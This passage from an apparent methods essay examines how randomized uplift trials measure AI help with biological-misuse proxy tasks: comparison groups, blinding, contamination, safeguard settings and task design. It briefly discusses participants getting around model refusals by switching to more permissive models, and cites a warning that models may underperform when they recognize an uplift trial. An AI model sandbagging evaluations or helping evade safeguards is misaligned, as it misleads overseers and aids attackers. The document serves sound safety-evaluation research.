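This is weak evidence that everyone benefited equally, because the confidence intervals were wide. For participants one standard deviation higher in reasoning ability, the odds ratio for AI's effect could have been anywhere from 0.39 to 2.27 times as large. The two-week limit also removed most of the variation in experience, which may explain why prior biology experience did not predict success, so the trial can't show how much AI would help someone with a year of training.

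### Whether to study novices or experts

One argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to commit mass murder, a country of 300 million people, 200,000 of them with biology PhDs, would have on average about 300 would-be attackers without a biology PhD and 0.2 with one. On this view, lack of skill has kept the novices from succeeding, and AI could remove that barrier.

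Those who favor studying experts reply that the intent to cause harm and the skill to do it are not independent. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate training in science, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefense researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. A trained person is also much more likely to succeed and may do more damage.

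Novice trials can also miss effects that matter. In the imaginary country, raising the success rate of 300 novices by 0.01 percentage points would add 0.03 expected attacks, while raising the success rate of the 0.2 experts by 10 percentage points would add 0.02. The change among novices would add more attacks, yet no feasible trial could detect it. If novices are a concern because there are so many of them, a null result in a trial of 150 novices offers limited reassurance.

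The strongest argument for studying experts is that they are likely to benefit from a better model before novices do, because they know what to ask and can recognize a wrong answer. If a developer waits for novices to succeed before strengthening its safeguards, skilled people may already have had dangerous help for some time.

Supporters of novice studies answer that experts have less to gain, since some could already do the work. They can also question whether experts always benefit first. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. But those experts had no AI, so the result doesn't show how much AI would have helped them. The tests also involved no physical work, and the laboratory trial found no comparable gain among novices.

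Novice studies suit a developer asking whether a model gives untrained people a new route to causing harm, while expert studies are more useful as an early warning. There is also a good case for studying people in between, such as biology graduates who lack one important technique. They are less likely than novices to score at the floor and less likely than specialists to score at the ceiling, and a single gap in knowledge may be all that keeps them from succeeding. The eligibility rules of both the Amazon study and the laboratory trial would exclude many of them.

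Expert trials in 2025 and 2026 have mostly been written exercises run by AI developers, such as Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the laboratory trial, wants researchers to start piloting new designs for expert studies now. It expects them to be substantially harder to run for three reasons:

- **Recruitment.** Expert teams are harder to recruit than novices. Experts also differ more from one another, since a recent graduate and a professor with 20 years of experience may both qualify.
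- **Outcomes.** Researchers can check whether a novice has completed an established procedure. If experts are working on a new problem, there may be no agreed answer to score them against.
- **Oversight.** Experts working on an unsolved problem could produce knowledge that is itself dangerous, so the study needs closer supervision than one in which novices repeat a known, harmless procedure.

A crossover design reduces the problem of differences between experts by comparing two results from the same person, one on a task done with AI and one on a matched task done without it. The order has to be random, or practice and fatigue will distort the estimate. Gupta and colleagues used a crossover group in which everyone planned without AI on the first day and revised the same plan with AI on the second, so some of that group's measured improvement could have come from the extra time.

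## Setting the comparison condition and keeping the groups apart

Researchers have to decide what participants without the AI system may use instead. Suppose 17% of people complete a task with a new model and the internet. The table gives invented success rates for people with other resources, and the uplift depends on which of these groups is used for comparison.

| What the comparison group has | Success rate | Uplift from the new model (points) | Question the comparison answers |
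|---|---|---|---|
| No resources | 1% | 16 | How much do AI and the internet together add to what people already know? |
| Internet without AI | 5% | 12 | How much does AI add to ordinary online information? |
| Internet with AI built into search | 9% | 8 | How much does the model add to what a normal search now provides? |
| An older or openly available model | 14% | 3 | How much does the new model add to AI that people can already get? |
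| A human tutor | 30% | −13 | Can the model replace an expert adviser? |

If the comparison group has no resources, the study exaggerates the danger, because the model's measured effect includes the benefit of facts that anyone could look up. Comparison with a human tutor is most relevant to laboratory work, where beginners have traditionally learned tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to get from text) by working beside someone experienced.

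Paskov and colleagues found that studies vary widely in what they give the comparison group. Some allow only internet search or other non-AI tools, while others provide human experts or different software. Chatbots also don't replace any single earlier tool. Programmers, for example, had autocomplete before AI assistants. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed therefore want researchers to state which technology or way of working the AI displaces.

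The best comparison group depends on the decision the study will inform. If a government wants to know how far AI has changed the threat from lone attackers, the comparison group should have the internet but no AI. A developer asking what its next release would add needs a comparison group with the best model that attackers can already get. But if every company measures its release against its rivals' models, each can truthfully report a small effect while the total effect of AI keeps growing.

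Researchers also need to define "internet access". In the 2025 laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues let the internet group use search engines, research databases, online courses, textbooks and videos. Participants could read forums and social media but not post, and the team blocked email, chatrooms and messaging apps. These rules prevented participants from getting help from other people, but they also meant that only the AI group could describe a problem and get a reply. A real novice could ask strangers on a forum, although someone planning an attack might not want the attention. Stricter rules could have inflated the measured uplift. Banning video, for example, would have denied the internet group YouTube, which both groups named as their most helpful resource.

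### The disappearing AI-free internet

Search engines now place AI-written answers above ordinary results, so researchers have to remove them. Zhang and colleagues had their internet group use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary, while Hong and colleagues used firewalls to block every AI tool they knew of. Neither method removes web pages written with a chatbot. Each year, the internet participants get in these trials looks less like the one a real attacker would use.

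People are also becoming less willing to work without AI. METR (2026) encountered this in its follow-up to the 2025 trial in which experienced programmers had worked more slowly with AI. Starting in August 2025, 57 developers submitted more than 800 of their own tasks, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition.

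The missing people and tasks were probably those AI helped most, so METR thinks its estimates understate the benefit. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (95% interval: 38% less to 9% more). For new recruits, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

This experiment measured productivity, but misuse trials could have the same problem. If heavy AI users won't risk being put in the internet-only group, the trial loses the people who are best at using AI. Those who do agree may be out of practice at searching and reading without AI. The measured uplift would then include how much worse they perform when a familiar tool is taken away.

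One solution is to let the comparison group use whatever AI is normal at the time, but this can hide gradual change. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose five successive models each raise success by 4 percentage points, from 5% without AI to 25% with the fifth model. If each model were compared only with the one before, the difference would be small every time. With 100 people per group, a study would have only about a 20% chance of detecting the first increase, from 5% to 9%. A trial comparing the fifth model with the internet without AI would have about a 98% chance of detecting the full increase.

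Researchers can avoid it by keeping one reference point fixed. A model that anyone can download suits this purpose, because its developer can't alter the copies that researchers already have. They would still need to recruit a new reference group for each trial, because comparing this year's AI group with last year's reference group would mix the effect of the new model with the effect of another year's practice with AI. A trial with three groups, using the internet alone, the fixed older model and the new model, could measure how much the new model adds over each of the other two. But splitting the same number of people three ways would make each comparison less precise.

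### Comparing one model with another

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot study published in November 2026, gave every participant AI, randomly assigning them to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time for the same task, making a script for fine-tuning (further training) an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

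This design avoids several problems from the earlier experiment. Nobody had to work without AI, and the researchers chose the tasks, so nobody could hold one back. Counting active human time also helps, because some developers in the earlier experiment did unrelated work while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken.

The pilot tested AI research work, not misuse, so the 1.8-fold figure is not direct evidence about biology or cyberattacks. It also comes from a single task whose result a computer can time, and the speed-up could be quite different on research that is harder to score. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 had doubled people's speed, for example, the total speed-up with Fable 5 would be about 3.6-fold.

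A speed-up is also hard to convert into a change in success rates. In a misuse study, working 1.8 times as fast would help participants a lot if they would otherwise run out of time, but very little if they were stuck on something the model couldn't explain.

### Assigning people at random

Whatever the comparison, researchers have to assign participants to groups at random, usually with a computer-generated sequence. Alternating between conditions is simpler but predictable. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the 47 participants who did coding and other long technical tasks. For the ten without technical backgrounds, they alternated AI and internet-only conditions from one task to the next. This let them compare each person's work with and without AI, but a participant who knows that AI comes next can save a difficult task for it. The researchers limited this by directing participants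 to whichever test had the fewest completed tasks.

Random assignment can still produce groups of unequal size, especially when there are few participants. Ten coin tosses split 7 to 3 or worse about a third of the time. Stratifying by education or another trait helps only if the groups stay balanced within each category. Researchers usually ensure this by assigning people in blocks. In a block of four, two people go to each group in random order. Anyone who knows the block size and the first three assignments can work out the fourth, so researchers often vary the size and keep it secret.

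They want secrecy so that whoever enrolls participants can't know the next assignment, a requirement called concealment. A recruiter who knows that the next place is in the AI group might offer it to a promising applicant and ask a weaker one to come back tomorrow. The groups would then differ even though the sequence was random. In the 1948 streptomycin trial, the organizers kept each assignment in a sealed envelope until they had accepted the patient.

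Hong and colleagues used a more elaborate version of the same idea:

1. All participants completed their safety and AI training before anyone was assigned to a group.
2. An independent statistician ran the assignment program, treating the morning and afternoon sessions separately.
3. The program took its starting values from the Randomness Beacon, a public stream of random numbers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The team had registered in advance which moments in the stream it would use, so nobody could try several sequences and keep a favorable one. Outsiders can also check the result.
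4. The statistician loaded the list directly into the study's database, which hid it from staff.

The program assigned all 153 people in a single batch, so recruiters had no upcoming assignment to guess. This is a stronger protection than keeping assignments in sealed envelopes. Studies that enroll people over several months can't assign everyone at once, so they depend more on concealing upcoming assignments from recruiters.

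### Who can be blinded

Blinding means keeping people unaware of the assignments once the trial is running. In a drug trial, patients taking a dummy pill may not know which group they are in, but participants talking to a chatbot do. Zhang and colleagues note that AI has no placebo. Comparing two models comes closer to blinding because researchers could hide the models' names, although regular users might recognize one by its style or speed.

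Participants who know which group they are in may behave differently, which can bias the result in either direction. People with AI may work harder out of enthusiasm, or check their work less because they trust the model. People without it may become discouraged, which makes uplift look larger, or try harder to prove they don't need it, which makes uplift look smaller. Education researchers call the latter reaction the John Henry effect.

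Paskov and colleagues say researchers can treat participants' expectations as a distortion or as part of realistic AI use. For misuse research, the right choice probably differs between the groups. A real attacker with a chatbot may well be enthusiastic about it, so enthusiasm in the AI group arguably belongs in the estimate. Disappointment in the internet group does not, because it comes from being randomly denied AI access, which doesn't happen to real attackers.

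Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using AI before half of them learned that they couldn't use it, which could easily have disappointed them. There was little sign of this in the data. In the internet group, 12 of 76 people left early or missed too many sessions, compared with 13 of 77 in the AI group, and the two groups reported similar frustration and effort. Between the second and eighth weeks, though, internet participants became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while AI users became less convinced that it had. Hong and colleagues had also turned away anyone who refused random assignment, which probably excluded some of the people most likely to resent the result. To limit disappointment, a study could also promise the internet group AI access afterward.

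Researchers can still blind most of the other people involved. The streptomycin trial used no placebo, but the specialists who read the chest X-rays did not know which patients had received the drug. In the laboratory trial, only two coordinators among the study staff knew the assignments. They carried the coded samples and had no part in design, assessment or analysis. Each participant had a nickname for daily activities and a separate secret code for labeling samples. The team mixed samples from both groups and tested them in batches, so no one could tell from a sample's timing which group it came from.

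Blinding the analysts mattered because the analysis plan changed. After the trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the success threshold for one task to a fifth of its original level, to reflect limits on the materials they had supplied. They also replaced the planned statistical test because so few people had succeeded. Analysts who knew the assignments could have chosen the threshold or test that gave the result they preferred. The team made both changes before unblinding, which largely rules that out.

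Even in simpler studies, researchers can partly blind the staff who deal with participants. Zhang and colleagues withheld the unpublished answers from the people who collected the data, so they couldn't give hints. They also withheld the results until data collection was over, so nobody could stop collecting when the results looked good. Blinding the graders of written answers is harder, because AI-assisted prose often has a recognizable style.

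### Contamination and shared tips

One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expects more cheating in AI studies than in drug trials, where people in the comparison group usually can't get the drug. A chatbot is far easier to get, since most participants already have one on their phones. Cheating does happen in drug trials, though. In AIDS trials in the 1980s, some participants shared their pills so that everyone would get at least some of the treatment.

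A short calculation shows how contamination shrinks a measured effect. Suppose the true success rates are 5% without AI and 17% with it, and a quarter of the internet group secretly uses AI with full benefit. The internet group's success rate becomes:

0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 17% = 8%

If a quarter of the internet group cheats, the measured uplift is 9 percentage points instead of 12, and the risk ratio falls from 3.4 to 2.1. If half the group cheats, its success rate rises to 11% and the measured uplift falls to 6 points. In general, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by the share of the internet group that follows the rules.

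In the laboratory trial's exit survey, 4 of the 76 participants in the internet group (5.3%) admitted using AI tools, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Even if all four had received the full benefit of AI, a true uplift of 12 percentage points would have shrunk only to about 11.4. The real number who broke the rule may be higher, since some people won't admit it. But such contamination shrinks a difference without reversing it, so it can't explain why slightly more people completed the main sequence of tasks in the internet group than in the AI group.

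To prevent cheating, Hong and colleagues issued laptops and phones, blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network, recorded activity with tracking software and put the two groups in separate rooms. These controls covered 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours over eight weeks. Outside those hours, participants could use their own devices, and the team could only tell them not to study at home or ask a chatbot for help. It is much easier to prevent cheating in a study that lasts one supervised day, but such a study can't show what someone could learn in two months.

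Logs can also miss some AI use. Zhang and colleagues recorded every request to the models on their own platform, but they acknowledge that participants could have used a chatbot elsewhere. They argue that most participants doing written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they worked in person for an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. This is plausible, though a person might also cheat to save effort or avoid looking foolish. Shortcuts without AI were possible too. A few participants found questions from two published tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early for one of those tests.

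Participants can also share tips with friends in other groups, and a firewall can't stop this. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees think such sharing is most likely where people already know each other, as in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces. They suggest recruiting from scattered places or scheduling the groups at different times.

Education researchers often assign whole classes or schools, so that friends end up in the same group. In a misuse trial, this would leave fewer independent observations, as testing teams does. Assigning whole groups also doesn't guarantee that people stay in their assigned group. In the Tennessee class-size experiment, about a tenth of pupils moved between small and regular classes from one year to the next. An intention-to-treat analysis can deal with such moves.

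Some of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommend an amnesty after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Participants are more likely to be honest if they have already received their full pay. The experts suggest excluding data from people who confess and removing rule-breakers detected by monitoring. ICH's warning about excluding rule-breakers applies here, especially since only the internet group can break a ban on AI. It is safer to do as Hong and colleagues did, keeping all four people in the main analysis and then checking that leaving them out did not change any conclusions.

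## Setting up the AI access and training its users

An uplift study needs to specify "AI access" as precisely as a drug trial specifies the compound, dose and schedule. A result for a free chatbot with a daily message limit may not hold for an unfiltered model with web search and code tools. Each setup also implies assumptions about the attacker in the threat model.

| Setting | What it implies about the attacker |
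|---|---|
| Model and version | Whether they can get the newest paid model or must use an older or free one |
| Safeguards on or off | Whether they can get past safeguards or obtain a model without them |
| Code tools and agents | Whether they can set up and supervise software |
| Web search by the model | Whether they find sources themselves or leave that to the AI |
| Image input | Whether they can show the model a failed result or must describe it in words |
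| Usage limits | How much money and patience they have |
| One model or several | Whether they can check one model's answers against another's |

Two of the biology studies gave participants generous access to AI. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues let the AI group use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, switch between them, or run several at once. They blocked other companies' models so the strength of the treatment would vary less. Zhang and colleagues offered several companies' models on one platform, along with Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports. They limited Deep Research to one request an hour, and participants used it on 37.5% of tasks.

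These settings suit studies of an attacker who can choose among several models. But neither study can attribute its result to a single model, and a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know that model's own effect.

### Safeguards on or off

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add classifiers, which are separate filters that screen questions and answers. A study that leaves these safeguards on measures the model and its safeguards together.

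Suppose 5% of people succeed with the internet alone, 8% with a safeguarded model and 17% with the same model unprotected. A study that tests only the safeguarded model finds an uplift of 3 percentage points. It can't show whether the model was unable to help much or could have helped but refused. If someone later gets around the safeguards, uplift could rise to 12 points without any improvement in the model. A trial with all three groups would separate the model's potential effect (12 points) from the part that the safeguards block (9 points). RAND's 2024 exercise had no group using an unprotected version of model A, so it couldn't show how much the model would have helped if it had refused less.

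Researchers should turn safeguards off to test whether a model needs them, and leave them on to test whether they work. Results with safeguards on depend heavily on how hard participants try to get around them. Volunteers who give up after one refusal will make the safeguards look stronger than they would be against a determined attacker.

Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers. The models could still refuse requests because of their training, but refusals were probably a smaller problem than in RAND's exercise because the trial's tasks were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones.

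Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards, but this doesn't support so strong a conclusion as theirs, that current protections "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. The figure comes from automated coding of participants' notes, and someone who doesn't mention a problem may still have had one. The same coding recorded model refusals for 22% of participants in the condition without AI, which suggests that it was unreliable. When the researchers ran four models on a long virology task without participants, two refused most or all of the prompts. But participants in the study could turn to another model after a refusal, so the safeguards they faced were only as strong as those of the most permissive model on the platform.

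### When the model changes during the study

Companies launched four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running (METR, 2026). Hong and colleagues gave the AI group GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so participants had GPT-5 for at most 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for at most five. Everyone in the group got each new model at the same time, so the comparison with the internet group remained fair. But the trial estimated the effect of a changing set of models over one summer, so it can't show what effect eight weeks with GPT-5 would have had.

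Changes to AI access during a study are more damaging when they reach only some participants. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection, so some participants finished their tasks before they could have used it. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results, but with so few users they could have detected only a very large one.

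Researchers know when a new model launches, but they may not hear about changes to an existing model's filters, tools or standing instructions. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was planning a cybersecurity experiment when a model that had been running code for the team began refusing more often, though its name stayed the same. The team could no longer access the earlier version.

There are three main remedies:

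- **Fix the version.** Paskov and colleagues suggest that providers guarantee an unchanged model for the length of a study, or give researchers secure access to a stored copy.
- **Log the configuration.** Researchers can record the version, standing instructions, filters and tools behind each conversation. They can also put the same harmless test questions to the model every morning, which may reveal a change that the provider hasn't announced.
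- **Analyze by period.** If participants join in waves, analysts can compare the AI and internet groups within each wave and see whether uplift changed after an update.

Analyzing results by period would have been less straightforward in the laboratory trial, where everyone started together. Anyone still working on a task on day 28 had not yet succeeded at it. If AI had already helped some people finish, the remaining members of the AI group would no longer have been comparable with those of the internet group.

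Using the same model version throughout also makes a study less realistic, since a real attacker would switch to a better model when one appeared. METR raises the possibility of a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models come out. It argues that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding a model is fairly easy once the participants are in place.

### Participants' skill with AI

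Two people with the same model can get very different help from it. Researchers can screen applicants for AI experience or stratify participants by it. They can also train participants, let them practice before the measured task begins, or provide an expert who helps them write prompts.

Giving participants an expert helper changes the threat model from a lone novice to a novice with a technically skilled accomplice. The internet group would need an equally capable helper for searching the web. Otherwise, some of the uplift attributed to AI would come from the human helper.

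The laboratory trial's four-hour course covered writing prompts, using images and documents, and dealing with false answers. Its generic exercises included nothing from the study's tasks. Because both groups took the course, the trial isolated the effect of AI access among people with that much training. If only the AI group had taken it, any benefit from the course's general problem-solving advice would have counted as uplift.

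After four hours of training, members of the AI group still varied widely in how they used the models. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show a model what has gone wrong in a laboratory. The true share may be lower, because the count excluded Claude, whose data did not include uploaded files.

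Heavier users did not do significantly better on the cell-growing task, the only task for which Hong and colleagues tested this. The odds ratio for success was 1.39 for heavier text use (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73) and 0.95 for uploading more images (0.59 to 1.52). They take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship between use and success, and suggest that participants needed more prompting skill than the course gave them.

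The claim about skill may be right, but these figures support it only weakly. The intervals include substantial benefits from heavier use, and nobody assigned participants to use AI more or less. People who are stuck tend to ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit of heavier use. A better test would randomly assign participants different amounts of training or access.

### When models do better alone

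On Zhang and colleagues' molecular biology test, novices with AI scored about half as much as models alone. They also scored lower on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills, with 0.422 compared to 0.605 for models alone. The researchers gave the models each question without worked examples, much as a user would by pasting it into a chat window, so novices who copied the answer from the right model would have scored about 24 percentage points higher on the molecular biology test and 18 points higher on LAB-Bench.

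There were exceptions, though none is strong evidence that novices improved on the models' work:

- On the test about handling human pathogens, novices with AI scored 0.413 and the average model scored 0.411, which is effectively a tie.
- On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI beat even the best model. But the study used only 18 questions from the exam, so the gap amounts to about one answer. Some participants had also found questions from this exam online.
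- On the long virology task, novices with AI beat the models' average. The researchers scored refusals as zero, which pulled that average down. They also gave participants a key scientific paper that the models had to find for themselves, and they graded people on fewer criteria in the final part.

One explanation for the general pattern is that novices underused good answers. Among participants with AI, 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing models' answers. Checking is sensible, but a novice may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

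Skilled professionals also underuse AI. In a randomized study of physicians, *First, do NOHARM* (2025), doctors with AI performed worse than leading models alone. Their chats averaged 1.8 exchanges, and the number of messages did not predict performance. The doctors often left the AI's appropriate recommendations out of their answers. If they had added all of them to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the AI. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) found that AI raised workers' accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though they gave its evidence only about a quarter of the weight they should have.

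In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarized in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. When the AI was stronger than the person, however, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. When the person was stronger, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone. A novice facing expert-level questions is usually weaker than the AI, so a novice with AI may do worse than the AI alone.

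Telling participants to trust the AI more is only a partial solution, because it can hurt their performance when the AI is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Greater trust would probably have raised scores on Zhang and colleagues' written tests, where the models were often right, but it could have lowered performance in the laboratory trial, where models often gave novices incorrect advice.

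For computer-based tasks, researchers should run the models alone on the same questions and report those scores beside the two groups' results. A skilled user should be able to do at least as well as the model, because they could copy its answer. Assisted novices' scores can therefore understate how much the same AI would help someone who knew when to rely on it.

### What a human study measures once agents do most of the work

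A person who copies a model's answers still has to ask the questions, but an AI agent can carry out a series of steps itself, which leaves the person less to do. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biology tasks for agents, a model wrote scripts for a laboratory robot to carry out a routine DNA procedure, and all three physical experiments succeeded. When a script contained an error, a person gave the model the error message, and the model consistently fixed the problem on its next attempt.

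If an agent can finish a task this way, running it many times is a cheaper test of its ability than recruiting 100 volunteers. But those runs can't show how many people would have succeeded without the agent, so researchers still need an internet group to estimate uplift. A human study can also show whether people give the agent a suitable goal, notice when it has gone wrong and leave it alone when it hasn't. Even passing on error messages can help. The robot scripts succeeded more often in the physical experiments than in simulation, possibly because the model did not always check its own work in simulation, whereas people in the physical experiments kept running the scripts until the errors were gone.

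Hands-on work limits how much an agent can help. If only 10% of novices can do the hands-on part of a task, a perfect agent for the computer-based part can't raise success on the whole task above 10%, unless it also improves their hands-on work or a robot does that work instead.

Agents also make time a less reliable outcome measure, as METR found in its experiment with programmers. Researchers could instead count how often a person had to step in, or assess how much expert knowledge the person needed each time.

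### Today's typical user and a skilled future user

A study of typical users should give them an ordinary product and little training. A study of what skilled users could do should provide extensive practice, the best available tools and perhaps expert support. One trial can estimate uplift for both by randomly assigning people to the internet alone, AI with minimal training, or AI with intensive training. If the success rates were 5%, 9% and 17%, uplift would be 4 percentage points for typical users and 12 for trained users. The intensive training should cover only the use of AI, because biology lessons would help people with or without a model.

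Recruiting people who already use AI heavily is quicker than training novices. But heavy users may also be better at the task itself, so researchers would have to randomly assign them to work with or without AI instead of comparing them with novices.

Even intensive training can't make participants fully representative of future users. METR points out that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But a lone attacker may never become as skilled as a participant with weeks of coaching, so the trained group's result could overstate the risk from that attacker.

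How much the skilled-user estimate should count depends partly on whether the developer can reverse its decision. A company can tighten the safeguards as users become more capable if it runs the model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights it has published. If it plans to publish them, it should consider the skills and tools that people will have years later.

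## Realism, time limits and scoring in written and computer-based tasks

Misuse studies cannot ask participants to carry out an attack, so researchers give them safe tasks that stand in for harmful ones, called proxy tasks. Even a perfectly randomized trial can mislead if the proxy task barely resembles the real work, ends too soon or is scored unreliably.

### From a harmful goal to a safe task

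Researchers can design a proxy task in four steps:

1. They split the route in the threat model into stages. Gupta and colleagues, for example, had participants plan separately for acquiring resources, production and deployment.
2. They choose stages where lack of knowledge is the main obstacle. Advice from a chatbot won't help much if the attacker's problem is money or a locked door.
3. They look for harmless work that requires the same knowledge.
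4. They ask experts whether success at the harmless work would be good evidence of success at the real stage.

Written and computer-based tasks provide limited evidence about a whole attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that the hardest stage of an attack limits the chance of completing it, and that in biology the hardest stages currently involve physical work and tacit knowledge. If so, a large gain on the informational stages may barely change the overall danger.

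For the third step, researchers must decide how closely the tasks should resemble dangerous work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the company Reflection AI, describes three tests that show the range. The first covers routine molecular biology, the second covers virology troubleshooting without explicitly hazardous material, and the third covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. Tests that are closer to dangerous work are more relevant but harder to publish. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) mentions private tests of workflows that map directly to harmful agents or to "intentional proxies" for them. Keeping tests private stops dangerous questions from spreading, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how good the proxies are.

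Researchers often skip the fourth step or leave it undocumented. McCaslin and colleagues offer model wording for a safety report, in which the developer names the threat model and explains why its expert consultants consider the test a good proxy. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues would also survey decision-makers before the study starts and record what each possible result would mean. This makes it harder to dismiss the proxy as unrealistic after an unwelcome result.

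A study can't test how AI affects choices that the researchers make for participants. Gupta and colleagues specified the weapon and the target in advance, which made plans comparable but left no way to measure whether AI helps someone choose a weapon or target. An artificial scenario may also change how the AI behaves. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that a model may underperform if it recognizes that it is in an uplift trial, which would make the measured uplift too low.

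### What each kind of task leaves out

| Task | What it tests well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Knowledge across many topics | Working out what to ask, and finding an answer without a list of options |
| Written plans | Organizing a project from start to finish | Any check that the plan would work |
| Long problem-solving | Keeping a series of dependent steps consistent | Other problems and routes, since a study can afford only a few such tasks |
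| Coding tasks | Producing something a computer can check | Everything that happens away from the computer |

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but they give participants a list that includes the right answer, which a real attacker would not have. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study of 2026, one participant without AI described working mostly from the answers, by elimination. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that AI systems had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice biology tests. Once a model gets nearly every question right, a test measures little except whether participants copy the model's answers.

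A written plan avoids this problem, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that experts' estimates of its chances of success are projections, because nobody can ethically carry it out. Coding tasks can be checked objectively, but a DNA design that passes the checks may still fail in a laboratory.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues used most of these formats in one study, with 57 novices in two cohorts. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered short and written questions over two months, switching between AI and internet-only conditions. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. Each of them typically did one long task, with or without AI. There were eight task sets:

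| Task set | Format | Tasks | Limit per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Select all correct statements | 60 | 1.5 hours | 5.1% without AI, 27.7% with it |
| Human pathogens | Select all correct statements | 40 | 1.5 hours | 10.4% without AI, 41.3% with it |
| Molecular biology | Select all correct statements | 40 | 1.5 hours | Higher with AI (25.3%) |
| LAB-Bench | Select one answer | 28 | 1.5 hours | Higher with AI (42.2%) |
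| Humanity's Last Exam | Short questions | 18 | 4 hours | Higher with AI (27.8%) |
| World Class Biology | Written answers | 20 | 6 hours | Higher with AI |
| ABC-Bench | Coding | 3 | 5 hours | Gains on two tasks, zero for both groups on the third |
| Long virology task | Multi-step design | 1 | 13 hours | 58.2% without AI, 53.4% with it |

AI access raised scores on seven of the eight sets, and the overall odds ratio was 4.16. The largest gain was on a coding task about DNA design, where the average score rose from 16.7% to 77.8%. About 15 people did each coding task, so these averages could reflect one success among six people without AI and seven among nine with it. Everyone scored zero on another coding task, which is an example of a floor effect.

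Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests, but the two groups worked under different conditions. Experts scored 22.2% on the virology test and 31.0% on the human pathogen test, below the novices with AI, while their 32.5% on molecular biology was higher than the novices' 25.3%. Novices had up to 90 minutes per question and experts had 15 to 30, but the experts' questions were matched to their specialties and the novices' were not. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same questions and the same time.

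The study's biggest weakness is that ten people supplied all the answers for six of the eight task sets. Most questions went to only two participants. Hundreds of answers help average out differences between questions, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general. These ten also switched conditions repeatedly over two months, so something they learned from a model one day could have helped them when they later worked without it, which would make uplift look smaller.

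Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' self-reported backgrounds. Some participants had experience testing language models, which may have made them better than average at using AI. One person working without AI on LAB-Bench mentioned drawing on past laboratory work, which is surprising in a study of novices.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI may be lowering the barrier posed by "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge." Their results support this for specialized expertise, at least for questions on a screen, but provide almost no evidence about tacit knowledge, because nobody in the study had to do anything by hand.

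### Why the long virology task showed no gain

In the long virology task, participants had up to two hours to read, then worked through six linked problems, with a limit of one hour for the first and two hours for each of the others. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the published paper that documents the method behind the task. They think this explains why AI didn't help, since participants only had to interpret the key source, not find it.

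This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. With about 15 people on the task, chance could easily have hidden a moderate benefit. The two groups scored the same on the first problem, the AI group did better on the fourth, and the internet group did better on the second, third and fifth. These differences could be noise. The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the final problem's instructions, so they graded people on seven criteria instead of ten. Both groups had the same instructions, so this mistake doesn't explain the lack of a gain from AI.

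Researchers could test whether AI mainly helps people find sources by randomly giving the paper to half of each group. If so, AI should raise scores among people without the paper and have little effect on the rest.

Even if the explanation is right, supplying the paper may not have made the task less realistic. A determined attacker with months to search might well find the paper without AI. The result with the paper could then be closer to the uplift such a person would get, while a test without it would be more relevant to someone who gives up after an afternoon.

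### Hours in a study and months in a campaign

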